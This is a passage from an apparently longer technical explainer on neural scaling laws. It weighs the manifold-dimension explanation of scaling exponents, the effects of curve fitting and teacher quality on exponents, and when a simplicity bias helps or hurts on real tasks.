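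Sharma and Kaplan tested the reasoning behind the formula in two further experiments. When they replaced the squared error with the error to the power $p$, the exponent changed to about $2p/d$, as predicted. They also added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six different inputs. The total dimension was about the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but the exponent was the one expected for the six-input teacher alone, since a student can learn the two parts separately.

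On CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks also had a dimension close to $4/\alpha$. The results for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of photographed house numbers were less clear, partly because the networks overfitted. The match was worse for language models. Their published exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the last layer of a small GPT-2 model. That measurement is compatible with the lower bound $\alpha\ge4/d$, but so is any dimension of 53 or more. Their method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

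*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) still calls the explanation simple and convincing, but the dimension it implies for language depends heavily on the formula and exponent used. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives $2/\alpha$ instead of Sharma and Kaplan's $4/\alpha$, and attributes the exponent of 0.076 to insufficient training. With a later exponent, it obtains about 5.7 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan's formula would give about 11 for that exponent and 53 for 0.076.

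The exponent also depends on how researchers fit the curve. A language model's loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) warns that leaving this minimum loss out of the fit can reduce the exponent to less than half its correct value, which would more than double the implied dimension.

Barkeshli and colleagues also found power laws when they trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on a random network of about 8,000 points, a task with no evident manifold. The loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of about 1.03. The formula would give about four dimensions for this exponent, but the task is to learn a table of probabilities for separate points, not a smooth function of a few variables. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*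 (2026) relates the power law for text directly to two statistical properties of language. The manifold explanation is therefore well supported for random teachers, has some support for small image classifiers, and is one of several candidates for language models.

### From a trained teacher to real labels

Results for a trained teacher and for real labels can differ simply because the teacher makes mistakes. An experiment in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows this. The teacher was a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 examples for five passes, and the students learned from a mixture of its labels and real ones, on the same kind of input. When the two kinds of label came in random order, the students' loss on real data soon stopped falling as the number of examples grew, at a level that depended on the proportion of teacher labels.

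In the third test, the experimenter should therefore measure students against the teacher's function and report the teacher's error on real labels separately. Repeating the test with a weaker and a stronger teacher helps interpret any remaining difference from the fourth test. If the finding moves towards the real-label result as the teacher improves, the teacher's mistakes probably caused the difference.

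For text, Barkeshli and colleagues built a similar sequence from trained teachers. They sampled text from language models with four, two and one layers, and from a simple model that predicts each word fragment from the previous one alone, then trained new transformers on each set of samples. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5, compared with about 0.75 on the random walks. The power law therefore carried over from the random task to real text, but with different exponents.

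### Whether the preference helps

A preference can carry over to a real task and still make the results worse. In the earlier two-weight example, the preference for small absolute sums lowered the error with one teacher and raised it with another. Real tasks also differ in which preferences help. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the activation functions that worked best on particular tasks. For image classification, the functions they found closely resembled the ReLU and its smooth relatives, so the usual preference for simple functions suited those tasks. Activation functions that favour more complex functions did better on some tabular datasets, regression problems and algorithmic tasks, and on some tasks where a simple but misleading cue competes with the intended one.

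Nobody could have predicted this division from experiments with random ReLU teachers, because such teachers usually compute simple functions. Using natural inputs does not solve the problem on its own, because the teacher is still a random network.

A trained teacher can also hide the harm an inductive bias does. If the earlier ReLU network that failed on sums modulo 4 were the teacher, it would label new sums incorrectly, and ReLU students that reproduced its mistakes would appear to generalise well. The failure would show only when the students' answers were compared with the real labels. The final test should therefore include real tasks where a bias towards simple functions helps and others where it hurts.
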